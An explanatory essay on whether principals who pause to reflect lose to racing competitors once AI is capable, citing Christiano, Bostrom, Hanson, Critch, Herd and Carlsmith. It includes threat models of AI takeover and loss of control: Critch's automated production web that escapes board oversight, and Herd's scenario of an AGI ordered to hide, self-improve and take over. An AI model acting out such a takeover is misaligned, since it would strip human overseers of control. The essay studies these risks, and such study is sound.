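# Competitive selection against principals who pause to reflect

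## The question and the terms it needs

Competitive selection against principals who pause to reflect is a problem in long-run AI strategy. It arises when several principals (people, firms or states) each command capable AI that does what they ask, and some hold off from using it fully until they have worked out what they want. The worry is that those who wait will lose ground to the rest, and that the goals that help their holders compete will end up shaping the world, regardless of what anyone would have concluded on reflection. Most of the argument has taken place in essays, talks and comment threads by AI safety researchers, who draw on older work about arms races, evolution and world government.

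### Two principals

In economics, a principal is whoever an agent acts for. For an AI system, the principal is the person, firm or state whose instructions it follows.

Suppose two principals, Gail and Walter, start with equal wealth and have equally able and obedient AIs. Gail tells her AI to gain resources, while Walter tells his to wait until he knows what he wants. Some years later, Walter has reached a view about what his wealth should do. The dispute is over how his position then compares with Gail's, and what has happened to Gail in the meantime. Either of them could also be a company or a government.

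Both AIs in this story work properly and have what researchers now call intent alignment, so the story differs from the more familiar fear of AI systems that turn on their owners. Paul Christiano gave the usual definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018): an AI is aligned with its operator H when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If Walter prefers oranges but his AI buys him apples because it believes he likes them, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano also treats finding out which thing is right as a separate problem. An aligned AI will try to solve it, as a good human assistant would, but may fail. So Walter can own a perfectly intent-aligned AI and still not know what to ask of it.

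The related word "corrigible" has a narrow sense and a broad one. The narrow sense comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), where an AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it. This includes letting them alter it or switch it off, not deceiving them, and building only successors that behave the same way. The broad sense comes from Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), where a corrigible AI helps its principal notice and fix mistakes, stay informed, clarify his preferences, and acquire resources while remaining in control of them.

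The difference between the two senses of "corrigible" matters a good deal to Walter. An AI that merely accepts shutdown might do nothing to help his position while he thinks. An AI that is corrigible in Christiano's broad sense is already supposed to gather resources, so a principal can insist on corrigible AI without agreeing to stop gathering them. The argument over whether corrigible AI can compete is about this broad sense.

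### Deliberation, competition and who stands above them

Walter spends those years deliberating. Deliberation covers thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking with and learning from other people, settling disagreements, and finding better methods for all of these. It includes more than private reflection, so a country that spends a decade arguing over its constitution is also deliberating. Gail's AI is engaged in competition, which includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, buying advertising and, at the extreme, fighting wars.

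Persuasion can be part of both deliberation and competition. When Gail talks to Walter about what matters in life, she may be helping him think or she may be recruiting him, and an onlooker might not be able to tell which. This makes it harder to achieve decoupling, which means arranging that the outcome of deliberation does not depend on the competition happening at the same time.

How much Gail's gains matter to Walter also depends on whether anyone has authority over them both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name singleton to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this agency as one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine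 would qualify. Bostrom also counts a universal, self-enforcing moral code, provided it coordinates behaviour tightly enough. Under a singleton, Gail and Walter might go on competing, much as firms compete inside a state, but the singleton could limit what the winner takes.

A multipolar world has no such agency, because several actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. International relations scholars reserve the term for worlds with more than two centres of power (EA Forum wiki, 2021), but looser usage covers any world with more than one. Gail and Walter's world is multipolar only in the looser sense.

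Gail and Walter are a convenient example but a slightly misleading one, because an argument that works for two principals may fail for a large population, and vice versa. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), divides worlds of many AIs into two kinds. In an oligopoly, a handful of AIs face each other, and game theory describes how they behave. In a "fully diluted" world, there are countless AIs, and the large-population tools of economics and evolutionary theory fit better. Gail and Walter are an oligopoly of two, in which a single bargain or fight may decide the whole outcome. The idea of selection fits more naturally in the diluted case, where there are thousands of Gails and thousands of Walters and one can ask which type becomes common and which becomes rare.

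### Three ways to pause

Walter's instruction "Wait until I know what I want" could mean at least three things, and each would leave his AI with a very different amount of freedom.

Walter might mean that the AI should pause acquisition, that is, stop gathering resources while he deliberates. The AI may still guard what he owns, answer his questions and help him think, but it may not invest, build or expand. If Gail's holdings grow tenfold in the meantime, Walter's share of their joint wealth falls from a half to one eleventh, even though his own holdings have not shrunk.

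He might instead mean that the AI should gather as hard as Gail's does and postpone only the decision about what to use the gains for. This is pausing use, and it requires that the gains stay in a form that can later serve almost any goal. Christiano calls such gains flexible influence in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), named for the assumption that whatever strategy gains one actor long-run influence, a similar-sized group with other values can use an equivalent one. Money and computing capacity are fairly flexible, but a permanent alliance with a party whose aims Walter may come to reject is not. For long stretches, an AI under this instruction would do nearly the same things as one under Gail's.

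Or he might mean that the AI may gather resources but must bring each major step to him for a decision, which is pausing for approval. The AI can research, plan, prepare and negotiate, but it must stop before committing. How much this pause sets Walter back depends on how many steps count as major, how quickly he answers, and whether he can judge what the AI shows him. Intent alignment does not determine how often the AI stops to ask. Christiano's aligned AI decides whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is to its principal, how confident it is in its own guess, and how annoying the question would be. If the AI asks about everything, it can move only as fast as Walter does, and if it asks about very little, it is in effect pausing use.

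A principal can mix these. For example, a government might let its AI manage the treasury's investments freely, require approval for anything military, and forbid any claim to territory in space until its citizens had finished debating the issue.

The claim that pausing loses is almost a matter of arithmetic if it means pausing acquisition while others keep growing, but it is far more contestable if it means pausing use. People who seem to disagree about whether principals can reflect without losing out often have different pauses in mind. This happened in the comments under Christiano's 2019 essay. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about these questions, argued that an AI which respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and so will do worse than an AI that plans freely for the user's real goals. Those mistakes include failing to understand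 a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. The objection applies most strongly to pausing for approval, where the AI can do only what the human can follow. Christiano replied that he meant preferences like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which amounts to pausing use. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a particular bug. Another reader then listed six different things that "short-term" might mean.

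### Two claims that people run together

The first claim is that a principal who pauses ends up with a smaller share of the world's resources than an otherwise similar principal who does not. Walter could be richer than he has ever been and still have lost in this sense. Shares matter if the long-run outcome depends on how much weight each set of preferences carries, which is roughly how Christiano sees it. He expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, and thinks the open question is which of those outcomes they pick. Shares matter less if Walter wants only a modest, secure life that Gail has no wish to disturb.

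The other claim is that the values which survive are those that suit competition, and that these differ from the ones people would reach by reflecting. It can be stated without mentioning pausing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the underlying question in his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, where he looks for ways good values might have inherent disadvantages against rival value systems.

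Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose Gail gathers for ten years, comes to own nearly everything, and then reflects as carefully as Walter did, with her character unchanged by the decade. Walter has lost his share, so the claim about shares is true. The claim about values is false, because Gail, who is now in charge, holds values that are the product of reflection. If she and Walter would have reached similar conclusions, he may not mind much.

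Suppose that Walter chooses to pause use, that his AI keeps pace with Gail's, and that the two finish with half each. Walter has lost no resources by pausing. But over the same ten years, each of them has dropped whatever slowed them down. Walter closed the foundation that gave his money away, Gail gave up the long holidays in which she used to change her mind, and both have come to enjoy growth for its own sake. When Walter turns to the question he set aside, he answers it with values that the competition has shaped. Here the claim about values is true even though the claim about shares is false.

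Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is about what he calls an evolutionary future, one that competition steers in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The paper gives a historical example of selection in which nobody paused to reflect. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Nearly everyone became a farmer anyway over thousands of years, and humanity never decided on it. The example concerns a way of life more than values in the strict sense, and archaeologists would want to qualify it, but it shows that a practice can spread because it helps societies win, even if it makes the people who adopt it worse off.

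Millidge describes both processes among AI systems, where they are also distinct. AIs that put all their effort into expansion may outgrow AIs that use part of it to help humans, which changes who holds the resources. AIs may also revise their opinions as they learn from one another, which changes what the holders want and could happen even if every AI's share of resources stayed the same. Almost any direction of change leads away from human values, so even random drift would do damage.

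The two claims connect if the principals who pause are mainly the ones who care about getting the answer right. In that case, whatever shrinks their share also shrinks the influence of careful reflection, and this loss of share is one way competition selects values. The strength of the connection depends on whether caring about the answer has to make a principal slower, and that depends on which pause the principal has chosen.

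### The four positions

Dai holds that pausing loses, at least for a principal whose AI defers to his present understanding, because he sees a fundamental tension between corrigibility and long-term competitiveness. Christiano is the main proponent of the opposite view, that AI can compete while its principal deliberates, provided that people can build intent-aligned AI and that what it gathers stays flexible. Others think competition must be limited before anyone can safely reflect. Bostrom supports this by arguing that a singleton could steer a population away from dystopian evolutionary paths by deliberately changing which traits succeed, though he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. The remaining position, represented by Millidge, treats competition as itself a source of good values. Millidge's talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*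 (2026) is about how human values might survive in a world full of competing AIs, and its title implies that competition leads to such values only under some conditions.

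## The argument that principals who pause lose to those who do not

The argument that principals who pause lose is strongest when a principal's pause stops their AI from acting, either altogether or until they answer a question. Suppose Gail and Walter each own a company that builds data centres. Gail tells her AI to expand the company and use its own judgement. Walter tells his to hold off until he has decided what the company is for.

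### How the pauser falls behind

Gail's AI builds a data centre, rents out the computing power, and spends the rent on another data centre. Because gains like hers compound, Walter gives up both the income from the years he sits out and whatever that income would have earned later.

Meanwhile Walter's AI either stands idle or waits for answers. Suppose it may look for opportunities but must ask before it buys. It finds a plot of land with a good grid connection, prepares an offer within an hour and sends it to Walter, who wants three days to think. Gail's AI has standing instructions that cover land, and it buys the plot the same afternoon. When human staff needed a month to prepare such an offer, three days of thought made the process a tenth longer. Now that the AI prepares it in an hour, those three days are nearly all of the time the purchase takes. So the faster AI gets, the more a principal's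 thinking time holds him back relative to a rival whose AI no longer asks before acting.

After some years Gail can outbid Walter for things both companies need, such as electricity, chips and experienced engineers. She may also be able to coerce him. Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), points out that a stronger party can rob a weaker one openly, through a coup or a series of small assaults, or subtly, by influencing governments to pass laws in its favour. Gail might lobby for grid rules that suit large operators, or buy the supplier Walter depends on. Walter can then end his pause before he is ready or keep to it and gradually lose influence, and in either case his deliberation has little effect on the outcome.

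Each step depends on a condition that might not hold. Compounding matters less if Gail runs out of good sites and her growth slows. Waiting for Walter does little harm if few decisions are urgent. Gail's wealth gives her power over him only if he needs things she can outbid him for, or if the law fails to protect what he has.

The last condition determines how badly Walter loses. Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". In the usual biological sense, one type of agent gradually takes another's resources until the other dies out. But the losing type might also survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom thinks this too would be a disaster, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that the losers would have put to better purposes. Strict enforcement of property rights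 could protect Walter from the first kind of loss, but much less from the second, since Gail would still get to the unowned resources before him.

### Why people might race before anyone has fallen behind

In the story so far, Walter loses only after Gail has outgrown him. But he can predict this before he pauses, and Gail can predict that the same would happen to her if she paused and he did not. These expectations may stop either of them from pausing.

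A payoff table shows why. Each principal chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or to race (gather resources without pausing). The numbers rate how good each outcome is for each principal, with Gail's number first in each pair.

| | Walter pauses | Walter races |
|---|---|---|
| **Gail pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Gail races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both pause, each gets 3, because both reach a considered view and neither loses ground. If one races and the other pauses, the racer gets 4 and the pauser gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains on the other and neither has time to think.

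Gail does better by racing whatever Walter does. Racing gets her 4 instead of 3 if he pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if he races. The same is true for Walter, so they both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to pause does not help unless someone can enforce the promise, because a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. Caring more about reflection helps only if it changes the payoffs enough to make a pause worth more than a successful race.

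This is a multipolar trap, a situation in which each actor gains by sacrificing something they all value, so that all of them end up worse off. The best-known essay on such traps is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) summarizes Alexander as implicitly asking who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. Alexander's answer, "Moloch", is rhetorical, because no particular person or group is responsible. Neither principal in the table is at fault either, since both would sign a binding agreement to pause if they had one.

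Bostrom describes how such expectations could bring about almost at once a change that selection would have taken a very long time to produce. If powers that spend part of their resources on things that make life worth living foresee that less scrupulous powers will outgrow them, they may cut back on those things long before anyone overruns them. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, makes a similar point about states in a comment on the EA Forum. He wrote that most people following the matter believed China had not so far been racing towards human-level AI, and that whether it started would depend largely on how it saw American intentions. If those intentions are hostile, he argues, "foreign powers have little choice but to race us".

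The result changes if a racer gains less from facing a pauser. Suppose the 4 becomes a 2, and everything else stays the same:

| | Walter pauses | Walter races |
|---|---|---|
| **Gail pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Gail races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now if Walter pauses, Gail does better by pausing too, because she gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual pausing has become stable, meaning that neither principal can gain by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is also still stable, because a principal who pauses while the other races gets 0 instead of 1. Lowering the 4 removes Gail's temptation to race to get ahead, but she still has a reason to race if she fears falling behind.

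Gail should pause if she thinks Walter is more likely than not to pause. Let p be the probability, in her view, that he will. Her expected payoff is 3p if she pauses and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if she races, so pausing is better when p is greater than 1/2. In the original table, racing was worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is 1 more than pausing however much she trusts him.

More generally, if a racer gets g against a pauser, Gail should pause when p is greater than 1/(4 − g), provided g is below 3. She needs to be about 67% confident that Walter will pause if g is 2.5, and about 91% confident if g is 2.9. If g is 3 or more, she has no reason to prefer pausing, however confident she is.

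g could be lower if Walter's property were hard to seize, if other states penalised a racer, or if racing caused accidents that hurt Gail as well. It could also be lower if Walter paused use but not acquisition.

The argument also depends on the pauser's payoff of 0. If Walter is content with a modest life and Gail leaves him alone, his payoff might be 2, and he would do better to keep pausing even if he knew that Gail was racing. The numbers are invented, so the tables cannot show which situation people are actually in. They do show that the argument needs two separate premises, that racing against a pauser brings a very high payoff and that pausing while the other person races is very bad.

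### Colonists who spend everything on speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) mathematically models a race in which both premises hold. Robin Hanson, an economist, wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. He imagines a wave of colonists spreading between stars, which he calls oases. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony, and eventually launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary and that colonies are free to act on them.

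The number of successful offspring a colony can expect on an empty frontier is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after it has paid for a launch site, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. For example, a colony that can afford a million seeds, of which one in a thousand survives, will have a thousand offspring.

The key step in Hanson's argument is that colonies at the very front could not go on having a thousand offspring each, because some of their descendants would launch a little earlier or aim a little further. These descendants would have fewer offspring but would pull ahead and in time become the front, where the same thing would happen to them. The process stops only when colonies at the front travel at the highest average speed that still lets them replace themselves, with each having on average one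 surviving offspring. By then they have converted all their growth into speed and have no surplus left for anything else.

One way to do this is to toughen seeds against dust and radiation. If a colony has to launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive, and the risk per unit of distance is constant, it needs only a million seeds that are twice as tough. It should therefore be willing to spend up to a million times the resources on each.

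In Hanson's model, a colony that stopped to reflect and left its resources idle would drop out of the front at once. It is less clear that other pauses are a disadvantage, because the fastest colonists also wait while their resources are growing. With a constant risk in flight, Hanson finds that colonists at the front should not launch until growth at home begins to slow, because a colony that leaves while it is growing quickly loses more in seeds than it gains in time. He also finds that once the wave has settled into a steady pattern, colonists will wait any length of time for investments whose returns keep up with it.

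A colonist could therefore keep up while postponing the question of what the resources are for, but he would have to postpone it for as long as the race lasted. Colonies at the front have no resources to spare, so any colonist who began using some for his considered goals would fall behind.

In Hanson's model, however, those who fall behind do not lose everything. Colonists in a hurry take only what supports rapid growth, so large quantities of starlight and matter remain unused behind the front. Hanson notes that slower waves of colonists might come for them later.

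Whether any of this applies to Gail and Walter depends mainly on property rights. Hanson leaves out property rights because it is hard to see how anyone could police travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Companies and states on Earth are much easier to police. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) suggests that some descendants might exploit their surroundings as fast as possible while others might aim for minimal disturbance, and that the mix depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

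### Powers that spend on what they value

Bostrom's 2004 paper applies similar reasoning to future minds on Earth, including people who have copied their brains into computers. Some of these minds keep up hobbies, friendships and other activities they value for their own sake, and Bostrom calls them eudaemonic agents. Others do only what helps them multiply and compete. He argues that the second type will come to dominate, even from a small minority, unless something changes which traits succeed. One country cannot solve the problem by taxing drudgery and subsidising leisure, because it would grow more slowly than countries that did not, and selection would then act between countries instead of between individuals.

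The losers in Bostrom's account, the eudaemonic agents, already know what they value and are spending resources on it, whereas Walter is still deliberating. Bostrom's argument applies to him only if deliberating puts him at the same kind of disadvantage. In one respect it does, because he isn't competing while he thinks. But the eudaemonic agents' disadvantage is permanent, so it will ruin them if the competition lasts long enough. Walter might finish deliberating after ten years and then compete as hard as anyone, so his disadvantage may not ruin him.

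Bostrom says there is no strong reason to assume that evolution will take the bad course by default, or to assume that it won't. Unlike competing plants or animals, he notes, intelligent agents can form alliances, perhaps permanent ones that they can prove they will keep. If a general war for resources broke out, the rival coalitions would bargain for support, and some eudaemonic agents might join the eventual winners on good terms. Walter could do the same if he was willing to interrupt his deliberation to make a deal and still had something to offer.

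### Firms that stop consulting their boards

In a 2021 post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch applies the argument to companies run by AI. In his story, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that do not hand over their decisions to it begin to fall behind, which puts pressure on the rest. Increasingly automated companies trade with one another because they can close deals faster, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Board members can no longer tell whether these companies serve humanity or merely keep it content. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

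Critch retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers, or banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same each time. In the version with the banks, some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" because it continues if one participant drops out, and "agent-agnostic" because it does not depend on who takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone might lead and the others keep going if one person wanders off. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who worked on the idea with him and comments as tkgilbert, adds that the conduct of particular firms will not explain the failure, so one should look at the structure of the whole market, including monopolies, unions and regulators.

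The main dispute in the comments under Critch's post was whether this is a story about obedient AI. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected that the AI systems were not aligned with the companies' owners. Christiano asked why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI was trying to benefit its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade at full speed and invest as efficiently as the rest, and its shareholders could still use the proceeds as they wished. He accepted that competition makes everyone produce and save a great deal, but denied that this determines what society does with the results. In the terms used here, Christiano was saying that the shareholders could pause use and lose very little.

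The objection has some force against the story as Critch first told it, since he describes the companies' real objectives as large, opaque networks that training had tuned for productivity. He gives a better version in a reply in the comments. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings make the company sluggish, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

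In this version the AI always does what its principals tell it to do, and they stop pausing for approval for the reason shown in the first payoff table. They lose control over individual decisions as a result. Critch thinks these small losses compound, because he regards alignment as a matter of degree. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

A remaining question is why a board could not approve the general strategy, skip the individual decisions, and collect the proceeds at the end. Christiano pressed Critch on this, asking what trade-off would stop a company from gathering resources while still answering to its shareholders about how to use them. Critch answered that entities with no plan except to acquire more tend to beat entities that want something else. He agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought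 that ignoring human values could give a large advantage early on, while several powers were competing to build up advanced AI. Neither of them measured that early advantage. Christiano thought competition would more obviously do harm through war, or through a race into space with insecure property rights, and that people should think about treaties to prevent these. Kosoy suggested that aligned AIs might work out how to cooperate.

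The story also requires markets to punish inefficiency quickly. A later reviewer, who thought the post was one of the most important on AI risk, still found this unconvincing. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel against automation. When discussing how AI companies might race to lower their safety standards, Critch also acknowledges that some industries have had races to the top.

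### Restraint when the first attack wins

Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, gives a harsher version of the argument that depends on neither markets nor slow growth. He expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to follow the orders of whoever controls it. He doubts that its controllers will use it to stop everyone else from building one, because this "pivotal act" might fail or start a nuclear war, and they may lack the nerve. In his scenario, AGIs that can improve themselves then spread to more and more owners, until one owner tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over.

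Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round. The risk of an attack grows with the number of players. If each owner independently had a 1% chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 9% a year with nine owners and 63% with a hundred.

The assumption of a single round matters because repetition can make pausing the better choice, even with the original payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that after each round Gail and Walter play another with probability d, and that each pauses until the other races, then races in every later round. Pausing throughout is worth 3/(1 − d) to Gail. Racing now gives her 4 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Pausing is at least as good whenever d is one third or more. But if Gail can win outright by racing once, Walter never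 gets the chance to retaliate, and the one-round table applies again.

The strongest objection in the comments under Herd's essay is that his premises conflict. A successful first attack is itself a pivotal act, so if pivotal acts are too hard, a first attack cannot stop newcomers from building AGIs and displacing the attacker. Another comment replied that a pivotal act can be possible but so bloody and dangerous that decent people put it off and the worst actor goes first. This reply works only if the attacker expects to survive and keep what it wins.

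Other commenters doubted that attackers would have such an advantage. One thought biotechnology might favour attack that strongly but was much less convinced about other fields. Another pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, and that an AI that foresaw a disaster would presumably warn its owner before carrying out the order. Herd notes that nuclear deterrence has held so far, though only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A commenter replied that more participants might strengthen deterrence, since an aggressor would face an alliance of everyone else.

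After the discussion, Herd still thought none of the suggestions were workable. He concluded that a handful of governments with superhuman AI might survive for a time, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to coordinate. He hopes the first people to control such systems will see the danger and declare a moratorium on further development.

The cautious owners in Herd's scenario may be pausing only use, but they still lose if someone else strikes first, because a surprise attack can succeed regardless of who had the larger share. Pausing use deals well with the case of Gail's data centres and partly with that of Critch's boards. It would not protect Walter from such an attack unless his AI also had the means, and his permission, to defend him without waiting for an answer.

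## The argument that competition decides which values survive

Walter could avoid every loss described so far and still end up with values he would once have rejected, as in the earlier case where he and Gail each finished with half. The worry in this section is what happens to people's aims, whoever ends up with the resources.

### What makes a future evolutionary

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition leaves the world persistently and significantly different from what the most powerful actors would have made of it if they could have chosen its course before the competition began.

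Assadi doesn't count compromises as cases of competition deciding which values survive. If Gail wants a world of gardens, Walter wants a world of libraries, and they settle on some of each, neither gets their first choice, but Assadi would still call the result chosen because they could have agreed to it at the start. He also leaves out competition that somebody set up for a purpose, as when firms compete for customers or politicians for votes.

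Assadi makes the comparison from the start of the process, not its end. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that many systems work better when the people in them like how things are, so the inhabitants of an evolutionary future would probably find it reasonable. This would not show that anyone had chosen it. Such a future is not bad by definition, since competition might happen to produce something people would have picked.

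A bad enough evolutionary future is a case of value erosion, a term coined by the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe for the lasting loss of what people value because competition penalises those who protect it. Assadi asks when the loss would be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe, one that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have achieved. He reasons that the best possible futures may be many times better than merely good ones, and that it would be strange if success in competition went together perfectly with goodness, since they are different properties. So a future that competition selects could be pleasant and still fall far short of the best. How far short depends on how closely competitive success and goodness are related, which he leaves open.

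Assadi cites the spread of farming as evidence that something like this has already happened. As farmers took over the land, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the choice. Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, and many sensible local decisions added up to a world that few of them would have wanted. He admits on Hear This Idea that no early farmer left a written account confirming this, but he finds it plausible enough to take the worry about the future seriously.

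### Two routes, and why a later choice may come too late

Assadi thinks competition could produce an evolutionary future by settling into a pattern that nothing later disturbs. Farming societies displaced foragers, but the industrial revolution then transformed farming societies because new technology changed which practices were competitive. If technological progress eventually stops, the practices winning at that point could keep winning indefinitely.

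Competition could also change what the competitors want. Someone who later got a chance to stop competing and choose would do so with values that competition had already altered. This is the greater danger for a principal who pauses use, because his whole plan is to leave the choice to his later self.

Assadi gives the example of a world in which digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Software is easy to copy and edit, so such minds could pass through many generations quickly. The minds that did their jobs best would spread, perhaps because they concentrated better, enjoyed work more or feared failure more. They might lose traits that did not help, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Bostrom has raised, they would stop being conscious. The minds might not find any single step alarming. If their descendants then tried to decide what the future was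 for, they would be quite different from those who had put off the decision.

### Four mechanisms

"Competition selects values" can describe at least four processes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Some holders of a value may dwindle or disappear. Suppose that 1% of the world's wealth belongs to people who want only growth, and that it grows by 5% a year. Everyone else spends a little more on other things, so their wealth grows by 4%. The ratio between the two fortunes rises by a factor of 1.05/1.04 each year, and the growth-seekers own half of everything after

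ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.04) ≈ 480 years.

If AI raised the two growth rates to 50% and 40%, it would take about 67 years. Nobody in this example changes their mind or gets poorer.

Imitation works differently, because people with the losing values survive and copy whoever is winning, as some foragers did when they became farmers. A forager who takes up farming may still wish he could forage, so copying a practice does not immediately change what a person values. His grandchildren, who have never foraged, may not share the wish. Imitation can also spread practices much faster than differences in growth do, since a firm can copy a rival's methods in a year without waiting for anyone to fail.

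A principal who delegates hands decisions to whichever AI is available, even if its objectives only roughly match his. Carlsmith notes that some things, such as clicks, are easier to measure than goodness and so may be easier to optimise for. If Walter's company needs an AI to run its marketing and the best one on the market pursues clicks, the marketing will aim for clicks, though Walter cares no more about them than before. Good intent alignment would remove this problem. Carlsmith therefore separates the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue one's values at all from any competitive disadvantage that comes from the values themselves. That disadvantage would remain even if alignment took no effort, and he suspects it is what people mean when they say something would still be frightening after researchers had solved alignment.

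Finally, means can become ends, as when Gail and Walter came to enjoy growth for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks competition steadily encourages this, because people who value power or growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over those who still hold something back for other purposes.

Secure property rights would stop Gail from robbing Walter, but they would not stop Walter from copying her or coming to value growth. Intent alignment addresses delegation, but not robbery, copying or this change in values.

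### Races that nobody wants and races that somebody wants

Carlsmith divides the problem differently, by whether the competitors would stop if they could. In *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, an interview by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he gives an arms race as the standard case of what he calls negative-sum dynamics. Both sides would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money elsewhere, so they are in a multipolar trap like the one in the first payoff table for Gail and Walter. He is fairly hopeful that people can escape such traps by agreement, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may help people bargain and make binding commitments.

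He thinks a harder problem arises when some values have an advantage because of what they are. His main example is power-maximising values, which treat growth and control of resources as ends in themselves. He calls their holders "locusts", though he has said he regrets the word because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose Gail now has such values and Walter's payoffs stay as they were:

| | Walter pauses | Walter races |
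|---|---|---|
| **Gail pauses** | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Gail races** | 4, 0 | 3, 1 |

Gail races whatever Walter does, so Walter races too. Gail gets 3 and Walter gets 1, and no other outcome in the table is better for both of them. Even if Walter offers her a perfectly enforceable treaty to pause, she has no reason to sign it, because it would reduce her payoff from 3 to 1.

Carlsmith imagines several groups expanding from galaxy to galaxy. A group that reaches a new galaxy could burn most of the galaxy's resources to travel 1% faster to the next one. People who want to live in the galaxy would hate to do this. So would an AI that wanted only to turn matter into paperclips, because it needs the matter, and it would agree with the people that nobody should burn anything. Power-maximisers would burn the resources and, on a journey that takes the others a billion years, arrive about ten million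 years earlier.

Carlsmith does not claim to know whether wasting a galaxy could increase speed, which is a question of physics. He is also more cautious in places about how completely coordination fails. Walter might get Gail to agree to a deal by giving her some of his own resources, and Carlsmith told Forethought that people who care about the galaxies would then be bargaining from the weakest position. So an agreement may be possible, but it would reward Gail for being willing to destroy what Walter loves. This is why Carlsmith is interested in preventing such values from arising or gaining power, though he finds the idea of preventing them frightening too.

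### Values that cost their holders something

Power-maximisers are an extreme case, and it is reasonable to doubt that many will exist. The interviewer at Forethought offered a milder case, in which peaceful gardeners share the Earth with an industrial swarm that wants growth above all else. If the gardeners decline to compete, they lose because of poor strategy rather than a defect in their values, since they could build factories now and garden later. Carlsmith worries about gardeners who do this and still lose, because the winning strategy requires them to give up more of what they value than the swarm does.

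He lists several such disadvantages. Decent people may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive political system might depend on tyranny or on workers who suffer, and anyone who objects must either forgo that system or bring about the tyranny or suffering. Some people will want to protect human bodies, which are fragile and give an enemy something to threaten. Keeping one's values from drifting may take effort, which those who don't care what their successors want can avoid. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others.

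Carlsmith suggests that less reflective or less cautious agents may win even when they are making mistakes by their own standards, and this is the point that bears most directly on pausing. Suppose the quickest way to expand a company involves treating workers, or perhaps digital minds, very badly. Walter looks into it and refuses. Gail goes ahead without asking, though she would have been as appalled as Walter if she had looked. The two may have the same underlying values, but competition favours Gail because she did not check. Carlsmith notes that this is a problem about rationality more than about values, but over time it has a similar result, because the outcome reflects Gail's neglect rather than her considered opinion.

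Reflection puts Walter at a disadvantage in two ways, and AI may help with only one of them. Finding out whether a strategy is acceptable takes time, which a capable AI could shorten from years to hours. But once Walter knows that the fast strategy is cruel, he must give it up, however quickly he found out. Gail might even have a reason not to ask her AI, since she would then have to choose between her conscience and her lead. However, a principal who never checks anything can ruin herself, because she will sooner or later miss a danger to herself as well as to others. Whether reflection is a handicap overall therefore depends on which kind of mistake is more common and how soon the consequences follow.

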